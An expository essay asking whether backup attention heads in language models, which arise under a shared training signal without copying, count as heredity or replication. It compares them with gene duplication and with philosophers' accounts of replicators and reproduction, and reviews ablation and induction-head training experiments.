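# Whether functional redundancy without copying counts as heredity or replication

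## Attention heads, ablation, training and gene duplication

Functional redundancy means that two or more parts of a system can do the same job, so losing one makes little difference. Genomes have a good deal of it, much of it the result of copying: an accident in a cell duplicates a stretch of DNA, and the descendants carry two genes where their ancestor had one. Large language models have it too. When researchers switch off certain components of a trained model called attention heads, other heads, known as backup heads, take over part of the work. But no step in the ordinary training of a language model copies one head to make another. The question is therefore whether redundancy that arises without copying can count as heredity or replication, the notions biologists use to say what natural selection acts on. Anyone who describes the parts of a network as rivals that survive and spread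 during training needs an answer to it.

### Layers, heads and the running sum

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all large language models are transformers. The most important one here is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, where they named backup heads. The model is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all.

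For every token in the text the model keeps a list of 768 numbers, a vector. The vector starts out as a code for the token and its position, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call it the residual stream, though "running sum" describes it better. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step from one layer to the next as

*z*(after layer *l*) = *z*(before layer *l*) + *a* + *m*

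where *a* is the total of what the layer's heads add and *m* is what its other component, a small feed-forward network, adds. After the last layer the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the logits into probabilities.

Each layer adds to the sum without replacing it, so whatever one head adds becomes part of the input to every later layer and of the total that determines the final scores. Two heads can therefore add nearly the same vector, and the scores depend on their combined contribution. A head in a late layer can also behave differently when an earlier head stops contributing, because its input has changed even though its weights (the numbers that training sets) have not.

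An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its query and key matrices determine how much attention each earlier token receives, and its value and output matrices determine what information the head moves and in what form it enters the sum. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small predicts this word and found 26 heads involved. Some detect that one name has occurred twice, others turn attention away from that name, and at the last word three name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and add a vector that raises its logit. To check that these three heads move names in general, Wang and colleagues ran the internal representations of many names through the heads' value and output matrices.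 The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises B's logit. Induction heads are also part of the circuit for the Mary sentence, where their output signals that a name has appeared before.

Researchers usually measure how much a head matters for the answer with the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases.

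There are two ways to measure a single head's effect on this number. Since the logits come from a sum, one can calculate how far the vector that a head adds raises or lowers the difference by itself, holding the final rescaling fixed. Gong and colleagues did this on their own prompts, where the intact model had a difference of 2.57. The three name movers together contributed 2.52, the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had listed as backups contributed 0.57, and the other 133 heads together lowered the difference by 0.77. The other way is to remove the head and measure how far the difference falls. It often falls by much less than the head's direct contribution, because other heads make up part of the loss.

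### Training by gradient descent

The weights of a new model, about 124 million of them in GPT-2 small, start as random numbers, and at that stage no head does anything useful. Training consists of showing the model text and correcting it. The measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-2 small gives the right name in the Mary sentences a probability of 49% on average; a probability of 0.49 makes a loss of about 0.71, and one of 0.9 would make a loss of about 0.11. For each weight the computer then works out the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

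new weight = old weight − *η* × slope

Here *η* is a small step size that the engineers choose. Training repeats this update for a very large number of batches of text. A single loss for the whole network determines the correction to every weight in every head.

Let *x* be the running sum after some layer, which includes *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₂, the outputs of that layer's twelve heads. Each output affects the loss only through *x*, so the slope of the loss with respect to a head's output is the same vector for all twelve heads. This vector is the shared gradient. For heads in different layers, the slopes differ according to what the layers in between do with the sum. How the shared gradient changes each head depends on that head's current weights, because the slope for a weight inside the head also involves the head's own attention pattern and matrices. If two heads in one layer began with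 identical weights, they would receive identical corrections at every step and stay identical, which is one reason engineers start from random numbers.

So two heads may come to do similar work because the same training signal acts on both. Training never copies the weights of one head into another. The heads do influence each other, since a head that already does a job well lowers the loss and so changes the signal that reaches the others. But this influence passes through the shared loss, and it is as likely to push a second head away from the job as towards it.

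### Ablation after training and during training

Ablating a component means switching it off or replacing its output to see what the network does without it. The crudest method sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a sort of constant, and they found the results noisy. They instead replaced a head's output with its average over sentences of the same grammatical form that contain three unrelated names. This removes information about which name the head was carrying but preserves the information that it was carrying a name. McGrath and colleagues substituted the component's output on another prompt, and averaged over 15 such substitutions because single ones gave erratic results. The choice of method can change the size of an effect a good deal. Gong and colleagues, who use zero by default, checked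 that their method of finding backup heads also worked under three other replacement rules.

All of these experiments use a trained network and leave its weights unchanged. The other heads respond to an ablation within a single pass through the network, using weights already fixed by training. A backup head was already present alongside the head it replaces, and the ablation only reveals what it can do. The phrase "takes over" can obscure this because it suggests a successor filling a vacancy.

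Ablation throughout training is a different experiment from ablating a finished network. One can leave a head out from the first step, which shows what training builds without it. One can also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's internal values at each step, so that the weights develop with some values always missing. Ablating a head in a finished network shows that a backup exists but not why training produced it.

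Wang and colleagues guessed in 2022 that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because it would have optimised the model to withstand the failure of its parts. A year later McGrath and colleagues found the same sort of compensation in a model of 7 billion parameters trained without dropout. Dropout therefore cannot be necessary for backups, though it may still encourage them. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent might itself break components now and then, a "natural dropout" that would reward robustness in the same way. More recent work by Gong and colleagues does not settle what causes backup heads, because it involved no training.

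### Gene duplication and the trace it leaves

A gene is a stretch of DNA that typically encodes a protein. Cells copy their DNA every time they divide, and errors in copying and repair sometimes leave a chromosome with the same stretch twice. A gene may be doubled in place, a copy may move to a new chromosome, or the whole genome may double at once (Birchler and Yang, 2022, *The multiple fates of gene duplications*). A cell can also turn a gene's RNA transcript back into DNA and insert it somewhere else. These copies often lack the neighbouring sequences that switch a gene on, and according to *An Overview of Duplicated Gene Detection Methods*, they frequently decay into non-working pseudogenes. The mechanisms differ in how much they copy, but in all of them the new sequence comes from the old one letter by letter, so a different letter in the original would have meant a different letter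 in the copy.

Duplication of any single gene is rare. *Novel Genes from Formation to Function* cites a frequency of 0.01 duplications per gene per million years. At that rate, a genome of 20,000 genes would undergo about 200 duplications every million years. The same review attributes more than a third of the genome of eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) to duplications and gene families.

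The two copies start out alike and then diverge. *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast* sets out a model in which they are completely redundant at first, so a mutation that disables either one does no harm. Usually one copy is then lost, as Birchler and Yang also report. In this model, both copies can last only if they give up complete redundancy, either by dividing the old function between them or by one of them acquiring a new function. Birchler and Yang add another way both can last, in which both become less active and the organism needs the two together to make enough of the product.

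Biologists test for redundancy much as interpretability researchers do. *Extensive non-redundancy in a recently duplicated developmental gene family* defines two genes as redundant if they perform the same function, such that inactivating one of them has no effect on the phenotype, the organism's observable traits. Some biologists also call a second gene copy a "back-up" against damage, as in *Gene duplication and the evolution of moonlighting proteins*. But the definition concerns only the genes' function, not their origin. Unrelated genes can converge on the same function, though this is the less common source of redundancy, and biologists do not call such genes duplicates.

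Biologists can distinguish duplicated genes from genes that have converged by looking for shared details that the function does not require. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter codons, and the 64 codons cover only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so most amino acids have several codons; leucine has six. Two genes that arrived separately at the same protein would not be expected to use the same codons, or to have matching introns, the stretches that the cell cuts out before it makes the protein. Recent duplicates match in both. *Molecular Trajectories Leading to the Alternative Fates of Duplicate Genes* reports that the human genome contains around 400 large blocks of recently duplicated DNA whose copies are more than 90% identical, and agreement over such lengths is hard to explain except by copying. Each copy collects its own mutations, however, so a very old pair may resemble each other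 only where the function has preserved the sequence, and descent is then difficult to prove.

### The analogy with backup heads

Backup heads pass the biologists' test for redundancy tolerably well. The model still mostly outputs "Mary" after the heads that normally supply that name are removed. Wang and colleagues write that each type of head in their circuit "has many copies", but they mean only that several heads behave similarly. But the eight backups' behaviour is rather mixed. Four closely resemble the name movers, two attend to both names equally, one favours the first mention of "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

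Duplicate genes start out identical and diverge, whereas attention heads start as unrelated random numbers and some become partly alike. If that is right, heads should not carry the kind of trace that duplication leaves in DNA. The nearest thing in the literature is an overlap between heads' weights, which is not a trace of duplication. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) compares the weights of heads in GPT-2 small directly. Each weight matrix of a head picks out 64 of the 768 dimensions of the running sum, and the paper measures how far the dimensions of two heads coincide, on a scale from 0 to 64 where unrelated random choices score about 5. Pairs of heads from the same class, such as two name movers, tended to overlap more. When pairs were ranked by overlap, a pair from the same class came out above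 a pair that did not belong together about 81% of the time, but so few pairs belong together that most of those near the top were still false matches.

This overlap resembles sequence similarity, but it is not the kind that shows descent. Two heads that move names must read them from the same part of the running sum and write their results to the same part, so their shared function would produce the overlap anyway, as Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest when they link it to the handling of similar information. The counterpart of an arbitrary spelling would have to be a feature of the weights that does not affect behaviour, and a head's internal coordinates are such a feature. A head passes everything through 64 of them, and one can rotate them, adjusting the matrices to match, without changing anything the head does. A copied head would start with the same internal coordinates as its original,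 but there is no reason to expect this of two heads that training shaped side by side. The measure of overlap ignores internal coordinates, so it could not detect the difference.

The analogy with gene duplication holds for what happens when a part fails, but it is doubtful for where the spare part came from. The same text and the same loss shaped all the backup heads, so a defender of the analogy might say that they have a common source. They do, but a common source of this kind can produce similar parts without copying, just as two locksmiths who cut keys for the same lock will make very similar keys without copying each other's.

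## What replication, reproduction and heredity require

Backup heads can do the same job without being copies of each other. This excludes them from a Darwinian process only if such a process requires copying, and biologists and philosophers disagree about whether it does. The loosest criteria, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin published in 1970, require only that offspring resemble their parents to some extent. Stricter criteria, for what the biologist Richard Dawkins called replicators, require a new thing to get its features from an old one. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) similarly treat replicative models of cultural change as a subset of selectional models, which are in turn a subset of evolutionary models. A population can therefore change without selection and undergo selection without replication.

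### Lewontin's conditions

On Lewontin's account, natural selection produces evolution in any population that meets three conditions: its members differ, the differences cause some members to have more offspring than others, and offspring inherit the features in question. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, stresses that heredity requires only a correlation, meaning that parent and offspring must be more alike than two members picked at random. Lewontin held that the mechanism producing the correlation does not matter.

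Some arithmetic shows why a correlation is enough. Suppose that the beetles in a wood average 10 mm in length, and that only the larger ones breed, with an average of 12 mm. If offspring keep a fraction *h* of their parents' departure from the average, the average length in the next generation will be

10 + *h* × (12 − 10) mm

With *h* = 0.5 this comes to 11 mm, and breeding from the largest beetles again would raise the average further. With *h* = 0 the offspring fall back to 10 mm and selection has no lasting effect. The calculation depends on the size of *h* but not on its cause, which is usually genetic but need not be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) describes a butterfly that feeds on a nasty-tasting plant, takes on the taste, and lays her eggs on the same sort of plant. Her young then taste nasty too, although no gene transmits the taste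 itself.

Heredity requires offspring to resemble their own parents more closely than they resemble other members of the population. If a drought turns a whole field of wheat yellow, each plant resembles its parent in colour, but it resembles every other plant just as closely, so there is no heredity for yellowness. Calculating the correlation between parents and offspring also requires knowing which member is the parent of which. Godfrey-Smith points out in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that all talk of heritability and fitness presupposes this knowledge.

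For Lewontin, a "unit of selection" is any entity that belongs to a population meeting his conditions. It can differ a great deal from its parents, as sexually produced animals do.

### Replicators and interactors

Dawkins thought that a unit of selection also had to last for many generations. Sexual reproduction gives every offspring a new combination of genes, so no animal's overall make-up recurs. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976) he compared organisms to clouds and dust storms, which are too short-lived for selection to build on over many generations. A gene can last that long through its copies. He defined a replicator as "anything of which copies are made" and held that only genetic material qualifies in biological evolution.

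For Dawkins, a good replicator has longevity, fecundity (it leaves many copies) and copying-fidelity. The line of copies is what lasts, since each new DNA molecule keeps only half the material of the one it was copied from. The need for longevity also limits a gene's length, because paired chromosomes swap stretches of DNA when a body makes eggs or sperm, and a longer stretch is more likely to be broken up. A species without sex would have no such swapping, so Dawkins would treat its whole genome as one replicator.

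In Dawkins's account, a gene competes with its alleles, the alternative versions that can occupy the same place on a chromosome, because a place taken by one allele is unavailable to another. The rest of the genome is part of the gene's environment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a genome may hold several hundred copies of one gene at different places, and these do not compete in the way that alleles do. Redundancy through copying therefore does not by itself make two genes rivals in Dawkins's basic sense, and a gene and its duplicate may both spread.

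The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected in 1977 that selection cannot act on single genes, because whole organisms live or die. The philosopher David Hull argued in 1980 that Gould and the defenders of gene selection were talking about different roles. One is the replicator, which Hull later defined as "an entity that passes on its structure largely intact in successive replications". The other is the interactor, an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that makes some replicators spread more than others. When soot darkened the trees of industrial England and dark moths became more common, the moths were the interactors and their genes were the replicators. Hull concluded that anyone who asks for "the unit of selection" should first say which role they mean. The claim that subnetworks are units of selection has the same ambiguity.

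Hull and Dawkins disagreed about bacteria, which reproduce by dividing in two. Hull counted the whole bacterium as a replicator, while Dawkins counted only its genome. One of Dawkins's reasons was that an organism does not pass on changes in its structure. If a plant loses a branch, its seedlings do not lack one, whereas a changed letter in its DNA can appear in the seedlings. One can therefore test for copying by altering the original and seeing whether the alteration appears in the new item.

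### Copying and triggering

Neither Hull nor Dawkins explained in detail what copying is. Godfrey-Smith's paper of 2000 tries to. On his definition, one thing is a replicate of another when two conditions hold:

(i) the two are alike in whatever respects matter, and

(ii) the original helped to cause the new item in a way that accounts for the likeness.

Condition (ii) is the main one that separates copying from recurrence. A photocopied page meets it because the marks on the original determined the marks on the copy. Human thumbs recur in every generation but do not meet it. Parents' thumbs no doubt contribute something to their having children, but they do not give the children's thumbs their shape, which is why a parent who has lost a thumb still has children with two.

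Godfrey-Smith also uses the definition to argue against one from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who described a replicator as something that can arise only where a structure of the same kind already exists nearby. An enzyme that a cell needs to make proteins would count as a replicator under their definition, because the cell cannot make more of the enzyme without already having some. But the cell only needs the enzyme to make more of it, and does not copy the enzyme's structure.

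The definition is otherwise broad, and a replicator need not do the copying. A page on a photocopier does very little, and genes depend on many proteins to be copied. So an attention head's inability to copy itself does not rule it out as a replicator. The original also need not pass on any of its material or cause the copy directly. A young bird that learns its song from adults hears the song, stores it in its nervous system, and later sings it. A change in either the sound or the stored song can be passed on, so Godfrey-Smith thinks such songs are good candidates for replicators. But as more factors contribute to a resemblance, it becomes less true that one earlier item was responsible for it. He sees no sharp line where replication stops, but suspects that much of human culture does not qualify.

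In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argued against Dawkins's proposal that culture consists of memes, replicators that pass from mind to mind by imitation. Sperber argued that very similar cultural items may form a causal chain, each prompting the next, without any inheritance between them. A critic's blog post, *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010), lists his conditions for true replication. For B to replicate A, A must be a cause of B, B must resemble A in the relevant respects, and the process that generates B must get from A the information that makes B similar to A.

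Someone who sees a random scrawl and has to draw it from memory will draw it badly. If she sees a five-pointed star instead, she will draw it very well, but only because she recognises it and draws the star she already knows. The star she saw caused her drawing, and the two resemble each other, but most of the information in her drawing was already in her head.

Contagious laughter is a purer case of triggering without copying. One person's laugh sets off another's, but the second person laughs with her own pitch and rhythm, and almost any laugh would have set her off. A telephone that records the first laugh and plays it back does copy it, because the recording has that laugh's pitch and rhythm, and a different laugh would have given a different recording. Tyler, in *More Memetic Misunderstandings*, defends memes against a related example, a joke that people retell with their own laugh at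 the end. He holds that the idea of laughing there passes on, and that the details that do not pass on play no part in cultural evolution. This is reasonable, but it accepts Sperber's distinction and applies it one feature at a time.

Applying it feature by feature does seem right. If the person with the star knows eight common shapes, and each was equally likely to come up, then seeing the drawing gives her 3 bits of information (2³ = 8) about which shape it is. The number of points and the angles between them come from her memory. If she had seen a square, she would have drawn a square, but if one point of the star had been slightly bent, she would probably still have drawn an ordinary star. Her drawing is therefore a copy with respect to which shape it is, but not with respect to the finer details. Godfrey-Smith makes the general point that something is a replicator for some changes of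 state and not for others.

The first of the blog post's two relevant objections is that the person must have learned the star from an earlier star, so copying did take place, only longer ago. That is probably true, but then her drawing descends from the earlier star, not from the one on the table. If two people learn the shape from the same book and each draw a star, neither has copied the other, however alike the drawings are.

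The other objection is Sperber's argument that children work out the grammatical rules of their language from what they hear, with the help of inborn dispositions, and so do not copy them. The post replies that the child's rule still gets its information from the parents' rule and meets all three of his conditions. This seems correct for the differences between languages, since a child who grows up among French speakers learns French grammar. But if children would arrive at a rule whatever language they heard, the parents' rule is not the source of the resemblance. The post also claims that only the result counts, meaning whether the rule recurs throughout a population. This goes too far, because thumbs also recur throughout a population without being copied from other thumbs.

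The economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2011), in *Underqualified*, define replication more strictly still. Besides causation, similarity and the transfer of information, they require a replicator to contain something like a program that turns signals from the environment into instructions for development. Genes meet this fourth condition, but photocopies, prions and birds' nests do not. They add it because they want to explain how living things and societies became so complex, which they think requires programs copied with few errors. They do not claim that all selection needs such programs, and they allow for selection that merely eliminates some members of a set.

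Godfrey-Smith argues that natural selection does not need replicators, even in his own looser sense of the term, because Lewontin's correlation between parents and offspring is enough. He admits that life on Earth relies heavily on replicators and that heredity without them might never lead to much. A set of parts could therefore fail every test for copying and still evolve by natural selection, provided that its members had parents and resembled them.

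### Reproduction, growth and material overlap

Heredity requires parents, so explaining heredity requires explaining what a parent is. In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith identifies three elements in the ordinary idea of reproduction. First, there must be a new individual, which separates reproduction from growth. Second, particular earlier individuals must be mainly responsible for producing it, which excludes cases where something new appears without definite parents. Third, it must be broadly the same kind of thing as they are, which excludes waste and artefacts such as a bird's nest.

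Reproduction is hard to distinguish from growth in plants. Hundreds of aspen trees may grow from a single root system, and a strawberry sends out runners that root and become separate plants. Many botanists say that such a plant only grows, and that only a genetically new individual counts as offspring. The ecologist Daniel Janzen extended this view to dandelions, which can make seeds without sex. He described all the dandelions that descend from one fertilised egg as a single very large, scattered tree with no trunk.

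Godfrey-Smith rejects the genetic criterion because it would mean that bacteria do not reproduce unless they mutate, yet bacteria evolve. He argues that whether two things are of the same genetic type is a separate question from whether there are two of them. If a strawberry plant's offshoots vary, produce different numbers of further offshoots as a result, and pass on their differences, he thinks the conditions for Darwinian change are met, even if one hesitates to call this "reproduction". But there must still be a new thing to count. Otherwise an oak would have more offspring every year just by growing, and differences in size would count as differences in reproduction.

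The philosopher James Griesemer has a stricter requirement, material overlap, which means that offspring must consist partly of what was once part of the parent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his account, *x* begets *y* if *x* at least partly brings *y* about, and *x* materially overlaps *y* if some physical part of *x* later becomes a physical part of *y*. If both hold, *x* progenerates *y*. Full reproduction also requires that the offspring can develop the capacity to do the same. Griesemer thinks that talk of replicators reduces heredity to similarity and leaves out the living matter that parents hand on. His requirement and Sperber's cannot be ranked by strictness, because Griesemer does not demand that offspring closely resemble their parents and Sperber does not care what a copy is made of.

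Retroviruses such as HIV are the main counterexample to Griesemer's requirement of material overlap between parent and offspring. The virus causes an infected cell to copy the viral RNA into DNA, and the cell later makes new viral RNA and a new coat. The new virus contains no material from the old one, except through accidental recycling, but retroviruses still have parents, inherit variations and evolve quickly. Godfrey-Smith calls this formal reproduction, because the parent determines the form of the offspring without supplying its matter. He concludes that natural selection does not in principle require material overlap. Griesemer has since answered that this over-interprets his requirement and that his main concern was that parents cause their offspring, which would make the disagreement smaller than it looked.

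Dennett put an invented case to Godfrey-Smith in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same title. A couple have their genomes sequenced, a program combines the two sequences as eggs and sperm would, a laboratory builds the DNA, and a child, Hal, grows from it. Godfrey-Smith agreed that Hal is their offspring, but the two disagreed about whether this makes heredity a transfer of information, as Dennett thinks, or only the re-creation of structure by an unusual route. On either view, what matters is that different parents would have led to a different Hal.

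A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of the same type adopt its fold. Those proteins already exist, with their own material and sequence, and the prion changes only their shape. Godfrey-Smith finds it very doubtful that this is reproduction, since it looks more like the transformation of something already there. The same doubt applies to attention heads, because all of a network's heads exist before training starts, and training only changes their weights.

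He also distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, reproduce with their own machinery. Collective reproducers, such as animals, are made of cells that can also reproduce. Scaffolded reproducers, such as genes and viruses, depend on machinery outside themselves. Something that depends on outside machinery can still count as a reproducer, but that machinery must make new items from old ones.

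### Darwinian populations by degrees

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 account starts by defining a Darwinian population minimally, as a collection of things that vary, whose variation affects how much they reproduce, and which inherit that variation to some extent. Many collections fit this definition, including some in which selection produces almost nothing. He therefore grades populations on several scales and calls only those that score well on all of them paradigm cases.

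| Scale | What it measures | What follows when it is low |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | how faithfully offspring take after their parents | errors undo improvements as fast as they arise |
| *V* | how much the members vary | selection has little effect |
| *α* | how far one member's reproduction reduces another's | types can spread at no cost to others |
| *C* | how smoothly success in reproduction varies with small changes in features | the population gets stuck in a poor state, with no gradual way out |
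| *S* | how far differences in reproduction depend on the members' own features | luck or location decides who reproduces |

The scale of competition, *α*, is the easiest parameter to misunderstand, because selection can operate even when *α* is zero. Take a dish with 100 bacteria of type A and 100 of type B, where each A leaves two descendants and each B three. After one generation there are 200 As and 300 Bs, and B's share has risen from 50% to 60%. With plenty of food, the Bs have not reduced the number of descendants the As leave, so *α* is zero. If the dish has room for only 200 cells, the same shares give 80 As and 120 Bs. Each additional B now takes a place that an A might have had, so *α* is above zero.

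The cells of an animal's body show how a population can lose its Darwinian character, a change Godfrey-Smith calls de-Darwinising. They descend from free-living cells that competed with one another but, as Dennett and colleagues explain, they now hardly compete unless they become cancerous. Whether a cell leaves descendants in the next generation of animals depends more on its location, such as the ovary or the skin, than on anything about the cell itself. The cells score high on *H* because they still divide and pass on their DNA, but low on *α* and *S*. Copying can therefore remain very accurate where there is little selection among the copies.

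### Four questions for redundant heads

All these criteria concern genes, organisms and elements of culture, and nobody seems to have applied them to backup heads in published work. Doing so takes some interpretation, but four questions cover most of the issue.

For a head to have a parent, some particular earlier head would have to be mainly responsible for its existence. A process that shaped both heads, such as training under a shared gradient, is not a parent in this sense, just as the drought is not the parent of the yellow wheat.

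Heredity requires that a different parent would have produced a different offspring. In principle, an experimenter can test this by altering one head early in training and observing the other. Finding the same alteration in the second head would show copying. Finding just any change would not, because heads also affect one another through the shared loss. Ideally, the experimenter would alter the first head's internal coordinates, which have no effect on what the head does.

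Another question is whether members leave different numbers of offspring, which we can count only if the first question has an answer. A head that comes to contribute more to the network's output has gained influence, but it has no more descendants than before. Treating this as reproductive success would repeat the mistake about the oak.

One member's success can reduce another's even if neither has offspring. Two trees that shade each other compete for light whether or not either sets seed. Two heads compete in this ordinary sense if one head's success at a task weakens the signal that would have trained the other to do it. This competition would count towards *α* only if the second head lost offspring as a result.

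## How several heads come to do the same job without copying

Whether one head is the parent of another depends on what training does to their weights. A real network has too many weights for anyone to follow the corrections by hand. A toy network with only four weights shares the two features of a real one that matter here. Its parts add their outputs together, as heads do in the running sum, and training uses a single error to correct them all.

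### Two parts and one error

Part 1 multiplies its input by a weight *a*₁ and then by a weight *b*₁. Part 2 does the same with *a*₂ and *b*₂. For an input of 1 the output is

*y* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂

Training should bring *y* to a target *T*. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(*T* − *y*)², its slope with respect to *a*₁ is −(*T* − *y*)*b*₁. With very small steps, gradient descent therefore changes the weights of part 1 at the rates

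d*a*₁/d*t* = (*T* − *y*)*b*₁ and d*b*₁/d*t* = (*T* − *y*)*a*₁

The same rule holds for part 2, with *a*₂ and *b*₂ in place of *a*₁ and *b*₁. Let *s* = *ab* be a part's strength, which is the amount it adds to the output. Its rate of change is (*T* − *y*)(*a*² + *b*²). If *a* and *b* start equal they stay equal, since each then receives the same correction, and *a*² + *b*² becomes 2*s*. So for each part

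d*s*/d*t* = 2*s*(*T* − *y*)

A part grows in proportion to the strength it already has, and its growth slows as the output *y* nears the target *T*. The factor 2(*T* − *y*) is the same for both parts at every moment, so they grow by the same percentage and keep the ratio they started with. If *T* = 1 and the strengths start at 0.02 and 0.01, the parts grow until they total 1, ending at 0.667 and 0.333. If part 1 is absent from the start, part 2 grows to 1 by itself.

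| Training time | Part 1 | Part 2 | Total | Part 2 trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.124 | 0.062 | 0.186 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.419 | 0.209 | 0.628 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.309 | 0.926 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.660 | 0.330 | 0.989 | 0.968 |
| End | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Trained alone, part 2 ends up three times as strong as when it trains beside part 1, but the network learns more slowly. It passes half the target at time 2.3, compared with 1.7 for the pair. If part 1 is switched off only after the pair has finished training, the output drops to 0.333 and stays there because the weights no longer change.

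In the rules for part 2, *a*₁ and *b*₁ appear only as a product inside *y*. So part 1 can affect part 2 only through that product, its strength, which changes the remaining error, *T* − *y*. Anything part 1 contributes makes this error smaller, which always slows part 2 down.

Different weights can give a part the same strength. Weights of 0.1 and 0.1 give a strength of 0.01, as do −0.1 and −0.1, and the part does the same job either way. The sign is therefore arbitrary, like the choice between codons that encode the same amino acid. If part 1 starts with negative weights instead of positive ones, part 2 still goes through exactly the same values and keeps the sign it started with. A copy of part 1 would have changed sign too. The two parts become alike because they share a target, so they fail Sperber's condition that the information behind a likeness must come from the original.

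Both parts matter at the end only because they started with comparable strengths. If part 2 had started a thousand times weaker than part 1, it would have ended a thousand times weaker. (If the two parts also learned at different speeds, they would not even keep their ratio, but that is a question about competition.)

### Eight heads, together and one at a time

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ran the corresponding experiments on attention heads. Their transformers have two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward networks, and take about seven minutes to train on a 2018 laptop. Each training example shows a handwritten character followed by a label, a different character followed by a different label, and then one of the two characters again. The network has to give that character's label. The pairing of characters and labels changes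 at random from one example to the next, so the network can't rely on memorised pairs and has to find the answer earlier in the sequence.

Previous-token heads in layer 1 add to each label a record of the character before it. At the final character, an induction head in layer 2 finds the label whose record matches that character and raises the label's score. For a while the network chose at random between the two labels it was given, with an accuracy of 50%. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%, and it also handled characters that had not appeared in training.

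The toy network helps explain the long wait and the sudden rise, because a part with almost no strength hardly grows. Singh and colleagues use their own toy model, in which three factors must multiply to the right value, and the wait is even longer. They chose three factors because they found that an induction circuit has three interdependent pieces, which record the previous token, match characters, and pass on the label.

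All eight heads in layer 2 came to attend more to the right label than to the wrong one, though to very different degrees. Head 3 did so first and most strongly. The model was trained without dropout, so this redundancy arose without parts being deliberately disabled. The same was true of the larger model that McGrath and colleagues studied.

After training, switching off Head 3 lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and switching off any one of the other seven heads made almost no difference. With Head 3 as the only active head in layer 2, the network still got 98% right, roughly the same as with the other seven heads and no Head 3. Accuracy misses much of what the heads contribute, because it measures only whether the right label has the highest score. When Singh and colleagues switched the heads on one at a time in order of strength, the loss fell each time. So the heads' contributions add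 up, as in the toy network, and the extra heads look superfluous mainly because the answer is already right without them.

Singh and colleagues then retrained the network eight times from the same random starting weights, each time with a different head as the only active one in layer 2 from the first step. A head whose output is fixed at zero cannot affect the loss, so it receives no corrections and its weights stay at their random starting values. Head 3 therefore never became an induction head in the seven runs where another head was active. Each of the other heads still learned the task almost perfectly when trained alone, though later than the full network did. Head 2 got only 75% right by itself after training alongside the others, but nearly everything right after training alone. Part 2 of the toy network likewise ends at 0.333 with part 1 present and at 1 without it.

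In this experiment Head 3 never exists, yet the other induction heads still form, only later. If Head 3 had been their parent, they could not have arisen without it, just as a duplicate gene cannot arise without a gene to duplicate.

The other heads' ability to learn the job without Head 3 does not prove that they learned it without Head 3's help when it was there, just as a pupil who could have done a sum herself may still have copied her neighbour's answer. The experiment shows that copying is not needed to explain the likeness. Copying did not happen, because the training rule has no step that transfers weights between heads.

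The starting weights seem to determine which head becomes strongest. Singh and colleagues trained the network from five random starts and found that heads that learned quickly on their own tended to be strong in the full network, though the correlation was fairly loose. Changing the order of the training examples made little or no difference. They compare the heads to runners in a race to reduce the loss.

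### Why Head 1 emerges early

One result does not fit the toy network. Head 1 emerged second in the full network and ended as the second strongest, but when each of the eight heads trained alone, it was the third slowest. The order cannot change like this in the toy network, where the part that starts stronger stays ahead whether the parts train together or separately. Training alongside the other heads must therefore have sped up Head 1 or slowed its rivals.

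Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads form to correct the errors that earlier ones leave, which they call the "residual heads" hypothesis. Their evidence is mixed. Head 3 on its own got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. If Head 2 had specialised in these, its accuracy on them should have been higher than its overall 75%, but it was lower, probably because these sequences were harder. The results for individual labels fit the hypothesis better. When Singh and colleagues gave each head a perfect attention pattern, so that it could go wrong only in passing on the label, Head 3 was relatively poor at two of the five labels. Heads 1 and 5, which emerge later, made almost no mistakes on those two.

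The researchers also trained Head 3 together with one other head at a time. These pairs learned nearly as fast as the full network, but the order in which the pairs learned did not match the order in which the heads had emerged. The test is fairly insensitive, since a pair's loss mostly reflects when Head 3 learned the task and reveals little about its partner. They concluded that they could not argue convincingly for or against the hypothesis.

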